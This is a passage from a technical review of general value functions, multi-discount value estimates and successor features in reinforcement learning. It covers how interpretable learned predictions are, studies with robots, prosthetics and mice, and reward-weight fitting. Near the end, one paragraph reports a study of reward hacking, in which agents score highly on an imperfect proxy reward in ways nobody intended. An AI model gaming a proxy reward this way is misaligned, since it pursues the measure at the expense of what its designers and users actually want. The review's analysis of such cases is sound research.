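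With 1,000 randomly generated policies, such tests were no longer practical. White and colleagues instead monitored the mean squared projected Bellman error, which they could estimate from the robot's ordinary behaviour. It measures the part of the Bellman equation's mismatch that the demon could still remove by adjusting the weights on its features. This error can fall to zero while the prediction remains wrong, because it leaves out anything the features can't express. In the earlier experiment it fell along with the error in the test runs, but for the 1,000 policies nobody compared the predictions with what would have happened under those policies.

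Each prediction in a bank like this is conditional on a policy. The prediction for rotating clockwise describes what the sensors would register if the robot rotated, but doesn't indicate whether it is about to rotate. To find out what the robot expects, a person has to know which policy it will follow and look only at the predictions for that policy.

### Three questions in full

The table sets out two questions from Sutton and colleagues and, in the middle row, one from Modayil and colleagues.

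| Cumulant | Policy | Discount | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every step | Always drive forward | 1 until the front proximity sensor passes a threshold, then 0 | If the robot drove straight ahead, how many steps would it take to get close to something? |
| Voltage times current, summed over the three wheel motors | Follow the wall, with a random action 5% of the time | 0.95, but 0.1 while the light sensor is at its maximum | How much power will the motors use before the robot reaches the lamp, or in about two seconds if the lamp is further away? |
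| The reading of the front light sensor | Take the action with the highest estimate for this same question | 0.9 | How much light could the front sensor collect in the next five seconds or so if the robot sought it out? |

The plain sentences are easier to read than the definitions but less exact. In the first, "close to something" means a high reading on an infrared sensor, so a solid object that reflected little infrared light might not count. In the second, the two seconds are an average horizon with no sharp cut-off, and a little of the power used after reaching the lamp still counts because the discount drops to 0.1 rather than 0. The third states a goal but doesn't specify which way the robot would turn, because its policy depends on weights that the demon has learned.

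Sutton and colleagues also allow one demon's output to appear in another's question. One demon might learn the chance of a bump within a few seconds of random movement, which serves as a definition of being near an obstacle. A second demon could then predict whether the robot will be near an obstacle when it reaches the end of the wall. If the first demon is inaccurate, the words "near an obstacle" don't accurately describe what the second one predicts.

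### Clear questions and opaque answers

Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022), in *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, argue that a GVF's question is interpretable by construction, since the cumulant, policy and discount together specify what is being predicted. They don't claim the same for the answer, which is the learned prediction. Suppose a demon predicts motor load as 0.6 times the current speed plus 0.2 times the current load. A person can see why the prediction is high, because each weight applies to a sensor reading. If the readings are first converted into nonlinear features, the weights apply to those features instead, and a person can no longer interpret them directly.

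The Critterbot falls between these extremes. Each of its 6,065 features switches on when one sensor, or a pair of sensors, is within a certain range, so a person could make sense of any single weight. But 457 features are on at any moment, and each prediction is the sum of the weights for all 457. In a neural network, even individual features usually have no obvious meaning.

Kearney and colleagues consider it an advantage that a person can examine each GVF separately, whereas many neural-network models of the world have to be assessed as a whole. Each GVF's question can be examined this way, but its answer is harder to examine separately when thousands of demons share the same features, because a gap in those features can distort many predictions at once.

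By the definitions used so far, a GVF can be readable even if nobody can tell how the agent arrived at its prediction. Its faithfulness depends on how the agent uses that prediction. A fixed program steered the Critterbot along the wall, so changing its light predictions would not have changed its path. An engineer can make predictions affect behavior by building GVFs into the value calculation, as Lin and colleagues did, or by attaching a reflex to a prediction, such as braking whenever the predicted time to an obstacle falls below 20 steps. Kearney and colleagues consider reflexes inherently explainable because the prediction directly determines the action, though they point out that an observer can't always tell a reflex from an ordinary decision.

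### What people did with displayed predictions

Kearney and colleagues also argue that people work better with a machine when they can see its predictions. They cite a 2016 study by Ann Edwards and colleagues on a powered prosthetic arm. They say participants distrusted the system when the predictions behind its decisions were hidden, and could understand it and make good decisions once the predictions were visible.

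Another of their examples is a 2019 experiment with a robotic third arm, in which vibrations driven by predicted motor torque helped the user position the arm precisely. In an earlier version, reported in *Using Learned Predictions as Feedback to Improve Control and Communication* (Parker, Edwards and Pilarski, 2014), five able-bodied participants moved a robot arm from side to side in a box and tried to approach the walls without touching them. They were blindfolded, and music masked the sound of the arm. In one five-minute task, a motor on the participant's shoulder vibrated when the arm hit a wall. In another, it vibrated when a GVF with a horizon of about 0.6 seconds predicted a high load on the arm. The total load was significantly lower with the predictive signal.

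Everyone did the predictive task last, so practice may have contributed to the result. The study also compared a warning before the collision with a signal during it. The walls never moved, so a simple rule that triggered the vibration at certain arm angles might have worked as well as a learned prediction.

The foraging study that Kearney and colleagues cite gives weaker support than their summary suggests. In *Learned human-agent decision-making, communication and joint action in a virtual reality environment* (2019), Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues tested a single participant, who was one of the co-authors. The participant collected virtual fruit whose value changed as it ripened, in three blocks of three 180-second trials. At night the participant couldn't see the fruit's colour, but a machine assistant could, and it played a sound when it predicted that a fruit was worth points. With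 the assistant, the participant foraged more at night but also made several mistakes while learning to interpret the sounds. Pilarski and colleagues concluded only that such help could be effective once both sides had learned a good policy. Also, the assistant predicted a fruit's current value, which involves no forecast over time.

Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, used a task that depends on timing. The participant collected heat in a warm spot and had to step away before each gust of cold wind, roughly every 20 seconds. A GVF predicted the wind, and a hand-held controller vibrated when the prediction passed a threshold. Two versions of the agent learned to predict the same quantity but represented time differently. When the gusts were evenly spaced, one gave useful warnings after the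 second gust and the other only after the sixth or seventh.

The participant nearly always waited for the faster learner's signal, but often moved before the slower learner's. This suggests that people's trust depends on how quickly an agent's predictions become good, even when both agents are predicting the same thing. Over ten sessions, neither agent significantly increased the participant's score, although when gusts were evenly spaced, the wind hit the participant less often with either agent's help. This pilot also had only one participant, a member of the study team, and Brenneis and colleagues say it can't support firm conclusions.

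*The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022), a later study of the same task, calls this kind of communication Pavlovian signalling. A fixed rule turns a prediction into a signal, here a single bit. The GVF's question and the threshold define the signal for the machine, but the person doesn't have this definition and must learn from experience what the vibration means. The experiments therefore show more about whether people can use an early warning than about whether they can read a bank of predictions.

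### Accurate but useless

Some of the same researchers have also made the strongest criticisms of GVFs as knowledge. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2022), in *What's a good prediction?*, argue that a prediction with lower error can be less useful, and illustrate this with a signal that switches on and off. Suppose the signal is 0 for 100 steps, except for five consecutive steps when it is 1, and γ = 0.3. The correct prediction, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, rises before the pulse begins and falls before it ends. A tracker, which repeats the current reading, is still at 0 just before the pulse, when a warning would be most useful. But it is right whenever nothing is changing, so its total error is only about 2.8. A forecast that rises and falls at the right times but is always 0.2 too high has a total error of 20. Squaring the errors doesn't change the ranking (2.2 against 4).

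Kearney and colleagues then tested what happens when other predictions depend on a tracker. An agent in a square Minecraft pen received 100 randomly chosen pixels of its view and a signal for whether it was touching something. Its basic GVF predicted whether it would feel a surface if it reached out. Two further GVFs, touch-left and touch-right, used that prediction as their cumulant, so they predicted what the agent could touch after turning. They trained two versions of this network 30 times each. In one version, the basic GVF had a detailed set of features. In the other, it had a single feature that was always on, so it could do little more than track recent touches.

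The tracker had a lower estimated error than the real forecast. The GVFs built on the tracker had only slightly higher errors than those built on the forecast, but their predictions were much worse. When the agent approached a wall and turned left, away from it, the touch-left prediction based on the tracker still indicated a wall on the left.

The error measure misled because it was an estimate of the projected Bellman error, the quantity that White and colleagues had used to monitor their 1,000 policies. In its simplest form, with δ for the temporal-difference error and φ for the features, this is

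E[δφ]ᵀ E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[δφ]

If the only feature is always 1, the expression reduces to (E[δ])², the square of the average error. This is zero when the positive and negative errors cancel out, however wrong the prediction is at any moment. A low value therefore means that a demon has done as well as its features allow, which is easy when the features are poor.

### Is an accurate prediction knowledge?

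Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, had found the same problem in data from a person controlling a robot arm. Two GVFs predicted the elbow angle over about 2.5 seconds, and the one that merely tracked the angle had the lower error. Kearney and Pilarski connect this to the traditional view that knowledge is justified true belief. If a GVF's accuracy counts as its truth, as Sutton and colleagues proposed, something else has to justify the prediction.

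One candidate is reliability, meaning that the prediction is accurate in general, not just once. Kearney and Pilarski reject this as insufficient, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A driver passes through an area full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. The driver correctly believes it is a barn, but would have believed the same of the fakes. Whether the driver counts as reliable depends on whether one considers barns in general or only those in the area. A GVF's reliability similarly depends on the states in which someone tests it, and Kearney and Pilarski argue that no fact about the world makes one set of states the right one.

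The purpose of a prediction often determines which states matter. For a collision warning, the moments before a collision matter, and a tracker does badly there on any measure. The argument therefore counts more against using a single average error than against accuracy as such. But someone has to choose the relevant moments for every prediction, which is feasible for one collision warning but hardly for thousands of demons.

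Kearney and Oxton (2019), in *Making Meaning*, object that a GVF can't supply general concepts. Using Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs, they argue that meaning requires the ability to apply a general idea to particular cases. A GVF that predicts bumps blends all the agent's past experience into one expectation, so it can't represent that the wall the agent hits now is the same one it hit 100 steps ago. Kearney and Oxton acknowledge that other theories of signs don't require this ability. Even so, a person who reads the GVF's forecast as "the robot expects a wall" is adding the idea of a wall to a prediction about a sensor.

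### Checks that an agent can run on itself

Because outside tests are so demanding, several researchers have proposed that the agent monitor its own learning. *Introspective Agents* (Sherstan, White and colleagues, 2016) suggests doing this with further GVFs. One uses a constant cumulant to count how often the agent visits a state. Another predicts the error of an existing GVF, and a third measure, the variance, shows how much the outcomes differ. In the paper's example, a robot on a three-by-three grid predicts the colours of the surrounding walls, and the colour of the upper wall keeps changing. In the upper-left corner, which the robot visits often, it has good reason to trust its prediction for the left wall but not for the upper one. The visit count alone would not show this difference.

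A newly added GVF can look just as unreliable as one that will never be any good, so Kearney and colleagues recommend tracking learning progress as well. They also discuss unexpected demon error, a measure of surprise that filters out errors from ordinary learning and random noise in order to respond to real changes in the environment or the robot's body. A person could use these signals to decide when to distrust a reading, but the signals may not reveal a tracker, because its temporal-difference errors are small and unsurprising most of the time. This is also how the tracker passed the test in Minecraft.

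For that experiment, Kearney and colleagues devised a check that examines the features. Their algorithm gives every feature its own step size, which grows when successive updates push the feature's weight in the same direction and shrinks when they don't. A feature that helps to predict the cumulant should end up with a large, stable weight w and a small step size α, so they average |w|/α over the features. The step sizes alone separated the good touch-left and touch-right predictions from the bad ones, but they didn't separate the forecast of touch from the tracker. The average of |w|/α made both distinctions. It has passed only this one test, in which the researchers already knew which prediction was bad, and it doesn't show what the bad prediction is tracking.

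### When people name every question

Maintenance engineers want to know how long a machine will keep working and what will break. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) expresses both questions as GVFs. For remaining life, the cumulant is 1 for every cycle of operation. For a failure mode, it is 1 if the machine fails in that way and 0 otherwise. With a discount of 1 until failure, the first GVF is the expected number of cycles left and the second is the probability of that kind of failure. No policy has to be chosen, because the system only observes the machine running. What each GVF predicts is as clear as for any GVF in Horde, although a neural network computes the predictions from a window of recent sensor data.

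Under the Bellman equation, a machine's remaining life now should equal one cycle plus its expected remaining life after that cycle, so the network can learn from fragments of records that stop long before the machine fails. Yan and colleagues compared this method with training the same network only on known outcomes, using NASA's simulated data on jet engines. On the most varied of the four datasets, with complete records, the average error in remaining life was 0.201 of an engine's lifetime with the Bellman method and 0.218 with the comparison. With a tenth of the data, cut into anonymous fragments, the errors were 0.244 with the Bellman method and 0.618 with the comparison. They chose some settings for both methods using results on the test engines, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

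Even here, the names can mislead, because NASA's data don't record which failure mode each engine had. The labels came from an algorithm that sorted the sensor histories into two clusters. A prediction of "failure mode 1" means that the engine will probably end up in the first cluster, and an engineer would still have to find out whether that cluster corresponds to a particular fault.

The discount can also change what a number means. For the jet engines, Yan and colleagues set it to 0.995. If an engine is equally likely to fail in mode 1 after 20 cycles or in mode 2 after 200, discounting reduces the score for mode 1 from 0.5 to 0.45 and the score for mode 2 from 0.5 to 0.18. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the scores become 71% and 29%, although the true chances are equal. Discounting can also lower the estimate of remaining life. If an engine is equally likely to last 100 or 300 cycles, its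 expected life is 200 cycles, but the formula that converts the discounted value back into cycles gives 176. Yan and colleagues explain that the formula is exact only when the time of failure is certain, and they describe the failure-mode scores as weighted by urgency, which an engineer could not tell from a display that labelled them "probability".

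## Can values at many discount factors show when an agent expects reward?

A value at one discount factor mixes the size of future rewards with their timing. The courier's prediction of 3 parcels could mean either three parcels on the first step or eight or nine on the eleventh. A second prediction at γ = 0.5 would separate these cases, because the first would still count as 3 and the second as less than 0.01. With exact values at enough discount factors, an observer could work out how much reward the agent expects at every future step. Learned values are never exact, though, and even small errors in them can badly distort the inferred timing.

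### From expected rewards to values

Let eₖ be the reward that the agent expects at delay k, where delay 0 is the very next reward. The value at discount γ is then

V(γ) = e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + γ³e₃ + …

The values at different discount factors are sums of the same expected rewards, e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on, with different weights. Mathematicians call V the z-transform of this sequence.

| Expected rewards | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
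|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at delay 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 3 at delay 20 | about 0 | 0.36 | 2.45 |
| Both | 0.25 | 1.17 | 3.43 |

If the agent expects only one reward, its values at two discount factors are enough to find the reward's size and delay. Dividing the value at 0.99 by the value at 0.9 cancels the size and leaves (0.99/0.9)ᵏ, or 1.1ᵏ, where k is the delay. For the reward of 3, the ratio is about 6.7, which is about 1.1²⁰, so the delay is 20. Dividing the value at 0.9, about 0.36, by 0.9²⁰ then gives the size.

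The ratio can be right even when the agent has barely begun to learn. If all the values start at zero and the agent learns them at the same rate, they may all be at half their final size after a few visits, and the ratio is still 6.7. An observer would get the delay right but estimate the reward's size at 1.5, half the true size. With a single discount factor, a low value could mean either a distant reward or too little experience. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent's values contain the timing of rewards throughout learning if the rewards are positive and always arrive at the same steps.

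The shortcut fails when there are two rewards. In the bottom row of the table, the values at discount factors 0.99 and 0.9 have a ratio of 2.9, which implies a single reward of about 3.8 at delay 11, a time when the agent expects no reward. The values at 0.9 and 0.5 imply a delay of 2.6. This disagreement shows that there is more than one reward, but three values aren't enough to determine two sizes and two delays.

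### Why working backwards is hard

The value at each discount gives one equation for the expected rewards at each delay. If no reward can come later than delay 20, there are 21 unknown rewards, and exact values at 21 different discounts determine them all. But rewards at neighbouring delays affect the values in almost the same way across the discounts, so the equations barely distinguish them.

Suppose an observer knows that reward can come only at delay 20 or 21, and the agent expects a reward of 1 at delay 20. The correct values are 0.122 at γ = 0.9 and 0.818 at γ = 0.99. If the agent's value at γ = 0.9 is 0.01 too high, solving the two value equations exactly gives a reward of 1.9 at delay 20 followed by a penalty of 0.9 at delay 21. Problems like this, in which a small error in the data causes a large error in the solution, are called ill-conditioned.

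Masset and colleagues therefore use a regularised inverse, which fits the values slightly less well but avoids large rewards and penalties that nearly cancel. The recovered reward sequence is blurred, with a hump around delay 20 instead of a spike. Adding more discounts can average out some of the noise, but no discount separates similar sequences well. For example, a reward of 1 at delay 20 and two rewards of 0.5 at delays 15 and 25 have values that differ by at most 0.018 at any discount, so errors of 0.02 in an agent's values could hide which sequence it expects.

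In simulations by Masset and colleagues, an agent moved along a track of 15 states with one reward, whose size and position changed between episodes. They added noise to the learning process and trained a small network to estimate the reward's timing from the values. Its estimates were more accurate with three discount factors than with one or two. When the track had two rewards, the estimates were more accurate with five discount factors than with three. They used a trained network because the linear inverse is very sensitive to noise. However, such a network also learns which reward sequences are common in training, so it could estimate the timing of an unusual sequence incorrectly.

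### Expected timing and uncertain timing

Even a perfect inverse would recover only the average reward at each delay. Suppose it gives 0.5 at delays 15 and 25. The agent may expect two rewards of 0.5, or one reward of 1 that is equally likely to come at either time. Both produce the same values at every discount factor. An even chance of +1 or −1 at some delay would not show up at all, because its average is zero.

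An observer who knows that exactly one reward is coming, and how big it is, can convert the averages into probabilities. Even then, a hump around delay 20 could mean either that the agent is unsure when the reward will come or that it is sure and the regularised inverse has blurred a spike.

Visits to states are easier to interpret than rewards because the agent is either in a state or not at each step, so the average for each delay is the probability of being in that state at that time. Masset and colleagues trace their linear decoder partly to a 2018 paper by Ida Momennejad and Marc Howard, *Predicting the future with multi-scale successor representations*. A multi-scale successor representation stores one table of expected visits for each discount, and applying the inverse to the entries for one state estimates when the agent will be there. The same would work for the courier's features,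 with one set of discounts for parcels and another for rough ground. But each probability covers only one delay. If the courier has a half chance of being at the depot at step 5 and a half chance at step 9, these probabilities don't show whether it will be there at both steps, one or neither.

### One policy for the whole bank

The transform assumes that all the values in the bank describe the same future, so they must all be for the same policy. An engineer can easily break this rule by learning a separate best policy for each discount. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which the agent chooses between two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its value at discount γ is 50γ − 50γ². The right branch is better only for discounts between about 0.28 and 0.72.

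If the agent learns a separate best policy for each discount factor, the value of the starting point is 10 at low discount factors, rises to 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and returns to 10 at high ones. No single sequence of rewards has all these values, because a value of exactly 10 at every discount factor below 0.28 is possible only if the agent expects 10 immediately and nothing afterwards, which would also be worth 10 at γ = 0.5. A decoder would still produce a sequence from these numbers, and an observer might not be able to tell from the output that the agent could never have that future.

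Masset and colleagues avoided this in an agent that played Lunar Lander. The agent chose actions using its values at γ = 0.99, and it learned 25 other sets of values, at discount factors from 0.6 to 0.99, from the consequences of those same choices. The nexting predictions of Modayil and colleagues' wall-following robot also met the condition.

### What agents do with several horizons

Most agents that learn values at several discount factors do so to act or learn better, without working out when rewards will come. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) wanted an agent to discount the future more like people and animals do. Many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose the larger sum if the dates were 365 and 366 days away. A single discount factor can't produce this reversal, because one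 extra day always shrinks a reward's value by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting can produce it because, in its simplest form, it multiplies a reward at delay k by 1/(1 + k), which falls steeply at first and then levels off.

The hyperbolic discount 1/(1 + k) is the average of γᵏ over all values of γ from 0 to 1, so a policy's hyperbolic value is the average of its ordinary values over all discounts. A weighted sum over a limited number of discounts approximates it. For the two rewards in the table, the exact hyperbolic value is 1/3 + 3/21, or about 0.48. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had earlier shown that an agent made up of many exponential discounters behaves hyperbolically. Averaging the values is also much less sensitive to errors than inverting them, because if every value is wrong by at most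 0.01, so is the average. Values too noisy to show when a reward will come can therefore still show accurately what the policy is worth under a different discount curve.

Fedus and colleagues connect hyperbolic discounting with uncertainty about risk. If γ is the chance of surviving each step and the agent doesn't know that chance, it makes sense to average over its possible values. They tested this in a simple world where longer paths led to larger rewards and each episode had a hidden level of danger. When the agent's assumptions about the danger were correct, its estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single discount.

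Their proof is for a fixed policy. Standard Q-learning would instead optimize a policy for each discount, and these policies can differ, as in the example with two branches. This problem doesn't arise in the simple world because the agent makes only one decision, but most Atari games involve thousands.

The hyperbolic agent, which used its values at all the discounts to choose actions, beat Rainbow, a strong DQN-based agent, in 14 of 19 Atari games. Fedus and colleagues then trained a second agent that learned values at the same discounts but used only one of them to choose its actions. It did nearly as well, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the extra learning, which shapes the network's internal features. An observer who decoded the second agent's values might learn when it expected points, but most of those values would play no direct part in its choices.

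Samiei and colleagues let the agent adjust the mixture itself. The agent learns values at ten discounts, all for the policy it is following, and acts on their weighted sum. A small network called a gate sets the weights according to the state. The weights determine how much a reward at each delay counts towards the choice, so in one sense they show how far ahead the agent is looking. But they are a poor guide to how far ahead the task requires it to look. In a task with a large reward that soon disappeared, the gate gave more weight to poorly suited discounts in five of the ten runs, yet the agent collected the large reward in all of them.

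Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, divide the value differently, with a method called TD(Δ). It learns the value at the lowest discount and then the increase from each discount to the next. If γ and γ′ are neighbouring discounts, with γ′ the larger, the increase W = V(γ′) − V(γ) satisfies its own Bellman equation, in which s is the present state and s₁ the next:

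W(s) = E[(γ′ − γ)V(s₁; γ) + γ′W(s₁)]

The value at the shorter horizon acts as the reward for learning the increase. The components add up to the value at the highest discount factor.

Romoff and colleagues suggest that a person could inspect the components to see how long the agent must follow its policy before it reaches a region rich in reward, or whether continuing is worthwhile. This works only roughly, because the components overlap and a large one suggests a broad range of delays. For the two rewards in the table, the components are 0.25, 0.92 and 2.26. The middle one includes 0.56 from the near reward and 0.36 from the distant one. The last gives the most weight to rewards about 25 steps away, but it still gives about half that weight to a reward 100 steps away.

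In one Atari episode, the longest-horizon component began to fall well before the agent lost a life, while the short-horizon ones kept following more immediate events. A person watching only their total would have found it harder to tell a distant threat from a pause in scoring. Across nine games, TD(Δ) helped most where rewards were frequent. It did clearly worse than the standard method in Zaxxon and Wizard of Wor, where rewards were rarer, though increasing the shortest horizon brought it back to a similar level.

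*Gamma-Nets* (2019) makes the discount an input to the network, so that one network can estimate the value at any discount. The paper tests this with fixed policies on a square wave, signals from a robot arm and Atari rewards. An observer can then request hundreds of values instead of a handful. But these values all depend on the same weights, so their errors are probably related, and averaging over many discounts may not reduce them much.

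### Predicting the next rewards one by one

Engineers who can change the agent's training don't have to invert anything. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, train the agent to predict each of its next N rewards separately, which they call temporal reward decomposition. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. At γ = 0.95, the values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, which look much alike. The separate predictions, already discounted, do not:

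| Action | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 3 | Delay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Both routes are worth 4 points before discounting, so the drone goes down only because the coins come sooner.

The network has N + 1 outputs for each action, and the last output covers everything after the first N rewards. After each move, training pushes the first output towards the reward the agent has just received, the second towards γ times the first output for the next state, the third towards γ times the second, and so on. The target for the last output includes both of the last two outputs for the next state, so that no reward beyond the first N is lost. For the next state, the update uses the action whose outputs have the highest total, so all the predictions concern the same policy, much as in Juozapaitis and colleagues' correction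 to reward decomposition.

The predictions are faithful because the agent chooses by their total, which changes when any of them does. They are meaningful only because each has its own training target. When Towers and colleagues trained the network on the total alone, the individual outputs didn't converge to the expected rewards.

Towers and colleagues took Atari agents trained by other researchers and used them as teachers for new agents with the extra outputs. With N = 25, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pacman, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for their teachers. The new agents had several million further steps of training, so the method may not have caused the improvement, but it did not obviously lower the scores. Training ran about 10% slower, partly because the teacher had to process each step too. An explanation produced this way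 describes the new agent, whose values were close but not identical to the teacher's.

At one point in Space Invaders, an agent with N = 40 predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot an alien. The first two predicted rewards appeared as sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead. The third was spread over two steps, and the fourth over about ten. DQN agents learn from rewards limited to between −1 and 1. In this game, that makes each reward either 0 or 1, so the expected reward at a step is also the probability of scoring. The widening peaks therefore suggest that the agent was less sure of the timing of later shots. In a game with rewards of different sizes, the same shape could instead mean several small rewards.

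Comparing the predictions for two actions shows how the choice between them affects expected reward over time. In the underwater game Seaquest, firing had a higher expected reward than doing nothing at one step, a lower one soon afterwards, and the same one from then on. Towers and colleagues infer that the agent would fire shortly anyway, so waiting would only delay the points. They also made saliency maps for individual predictions in Breakout. The network's prediction of reward on the next step depended mostly on the ball, while its prediction for 40 steps ahead depended more on the remaining bricks. They used their knowledge of the games to interpret these plots, and someone unfamiliar with Seaquest might not work out why one peak followed another.

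With a fixed number of predictions, much of the value can be left without timing. The agents used γ = 0.99, so if rewards come at a steady rate, about two thirds of the value comes from rewards beyond the first 40 steps, which are all combined in one output. Towers and colleagues can extend the range by grouping rewards, for example with six outputs that cover five steps each, but an observer then can't tell when within those five steps a reward is due. A discount bank covers long delays with fewer numbers, but an observer has to invert them to recover the timing.

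### Reward times in dopamine neurons

Some animals also appear to estimate future reward at several discount factors. Many neuroscientists think dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal a temporal-difference error, the gap between an updated estimate of future reward and the previous one. Masset and colleagues asked whether different neurons compute this error with different discounts. Eight mice learned that four odours predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 and 9.375 seconds respectively. When a mouse smells an odour, the water has not yet arrived, so the error mainly reflects the discounted value of the water to come.

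Masset and colleagues analysed 50 neurons. Some responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while others responded gradually less as the delay grew. An exponential curve fitted the responses of single neurons better than a hyperbolic curve did, and the estimated discount factors varied widely, with an average of 0.56 per second. An animal's hyperbolic discounting could therefore come from a mixture of neurons that each discount exponentially, as in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model.

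Masset and colleagues then built a regularised inverse from half of the trials and applied it to the neurons' responses in the other half. They rescaled the output into a probability distribution, which is reasonable here because each odour predicted a single delivery of water. The decoded times closely matched the real delays. The match disappeared when they shuffled the responses so that each was paired with the wrong discount. At the three longer delays, though not at 0.6 seconds, the decoder also did better than one that assumed the same discount for every neuron.

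The decoded distributions were fairly broad. Masset and colleagues attribute most of the blur to the limited data, because simulated neurons with the same number of trials gave similarly blurred results. The breadth therefore doesn't show that the mice were unsure.

The discounts seem to belong at least partly to the neurons themselves, even though the researchers estimated them from the same four delays that they later decoded. They had also recorded 43 of the neurons while the mice moved through a virtual corridor towards a reward. The discounts from the corridor correlated with those from the odour task (r = 0.45), and using them in the decoder still recovered the three longer delays better than shuffled data did. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, a study of rats, found differences on a larger scale, with dopamine signals having different time horizons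 in different parts of the striatum, a region that receives input from these neurons.

A set of average values can't distinguish a small but certain reward from a larger uncertain one. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) argue that dopamine neurons also carry this information. Sousa's doctoral thesis (2024) describes the underlying algorithm, time–magnitude reinforcement learning. It learns a joint distribution over the delays and sizes of future rewards, whereas ordinary temporal-difference learning keeps only a discounted average. The algorithm would therefore represent an even chance of two drops of water differently from one certain drop. The evidence comes from a small sample of 43 identified neurons in six animals, and 29 of the neurons came from just two animals.

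Decoding shows that the neurons contain information about timing, but not that the animal uses it in the same form. Masset and colleagues also used how much each mouse licked before the water arrived to estimate how steeply it discounted the future. They found no correlation between this estimate and the discounts of the mouse's dopamine neurons, and they leave open how the brain combines the neurons' different horizons when an animal acts.

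## Do the reward weights state what the agent currently wants?

An agent's predictions show what it expects to happen, but not which outcomes it is trying to bring about. In the formula Q = ψ·w, that information should be in the reward weights w. The courier's weights are 1 for a parcel and −0.2 for a unit of rough ground, which suggests that it wants parcels and would rather avoid rough ground. Whether it does depends on where the weights came from and whether it uses them when it chooses.

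### Weights that a designer supplies

Barreto and colleagues gave the weights directly to an agent that controlled a simulated two-joint robot arm. The arm had 12 possible targets, and φ held one number for each, which rose as the tip of the arm got closer to that target. The weights w were 11 zeros and a 1 in the position of the current target, so anyone with a list of the targets can tell from w which one is current.

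A supplied w is evidence of the task the designer set, which may differ from what the designer wanted. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, study agents that score highly on an imperfect reward by behaving in ways nobody intended. In their traffic simulation, the training reward gives weights of 1, 1 and 0.1 to terms for speed, acceleration and headway (the gap between vehicles). The true reward has a term for commute time instead of speed. The training weights accurately describe what the agent learns to pursue, but someone who read them as the designer's wishes would miss commute time.

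### Weights fitted to rewards

If nobody supplies w, the agent can estimate it from experience. At each step it observes the features φ and the reward r, and it looks for the weights that make the total squared error as small as possible:

Σ(r − φ·w)²

This is ordinary least-squares regression. When the features vary enough, the solution is w = (Σφφᵀ)⁻¹Σφr. An agent that doesn't want to store all its data can instead adjust w a little after every step, with a small step size η:

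w ← w + η(r − φ·w)φ

Suppose the courier starts with w = (0, 0) and η = 0.5, and the true weights are 1 and −0.2. It delivers a parcel while crossing a unit of rough ground, so φ = (1, 1) and r = 0.8. The update gives w = (0.4, 0.4), which credits the rough ground with half the reward. This error starts to shrink when the courier crosses another unit of rough ground without delivering anything. Then φ = (0, 1) and r = −0.2, and the second weight drops from 0.4 to 0.1.

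Because the update multiplies the error by φ, a weight can't change until its feature occurs. If the courier has never encountered rough ground, its weight for rough ground is still at its initial value. A fitted weight near zero can therefore mean either that the feature doesn't affect the reward or that the agent has no experience of it.

Fitted weights also lag behind changes in the task. Suppose the owner starts charging the courier 1 for each parcel instead of paying 1, the ground is smooth, and η = 0.05. The weight for parcels turns negative only after the 14th delivery following the change. Until then, it correctly describes what the courier is pursuing, but not what the owner rewards.

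### A new task or a new expectation

When an agent changes its behaviour, w can help explain why. The courier switched to road b when the owner changed the weight on rough ground from −0.2 to −2, although its predictions stayed the same. It would also switch if the weights stayed at 1 and −0.2 but it learned that road a would bring only two parcels, because road a's value would fall to 1.2, below road b's 1.4.

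An observer who saw only which road had the higher value couldn't tell these cases apart. With records of ψ and w from before and after the switch, the observer could see whether the courier's rewards or its expectations had changed. A single value function doesn't separate the two, and this distinction may be the most useful thing a person can learn from the weights.

Even with named features, a weight can be ambiguous. Barreto and colleagues point out that it may reflect how available something is as well as how desirable it is. If φ counts parcels loaded and half of them can't be delivered, regression will halve the weight even though each delivery earns the same reward as before. The overall size of w also doesn't affect the choices of an agent that always takes the action with the highest value, so the courier would make the same choices with weights of 10 and −2.

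### How well did fitted weights match the task?

The largest test by Barreto and colleagues used a simulated space of four rooms with 12 objects of three classes. Each of the 250 tasks lasted 20,000 steps and set a new random reward between −1 and 1 for touching each class of object. Reaching the goal always earned 1. Four features recorded contact with each class of object and arrival at the goal, so the true w was the list of four rewards. The agent was told when the task changed. It then stored its successor features and fitted a new w, starting from small random numbers.

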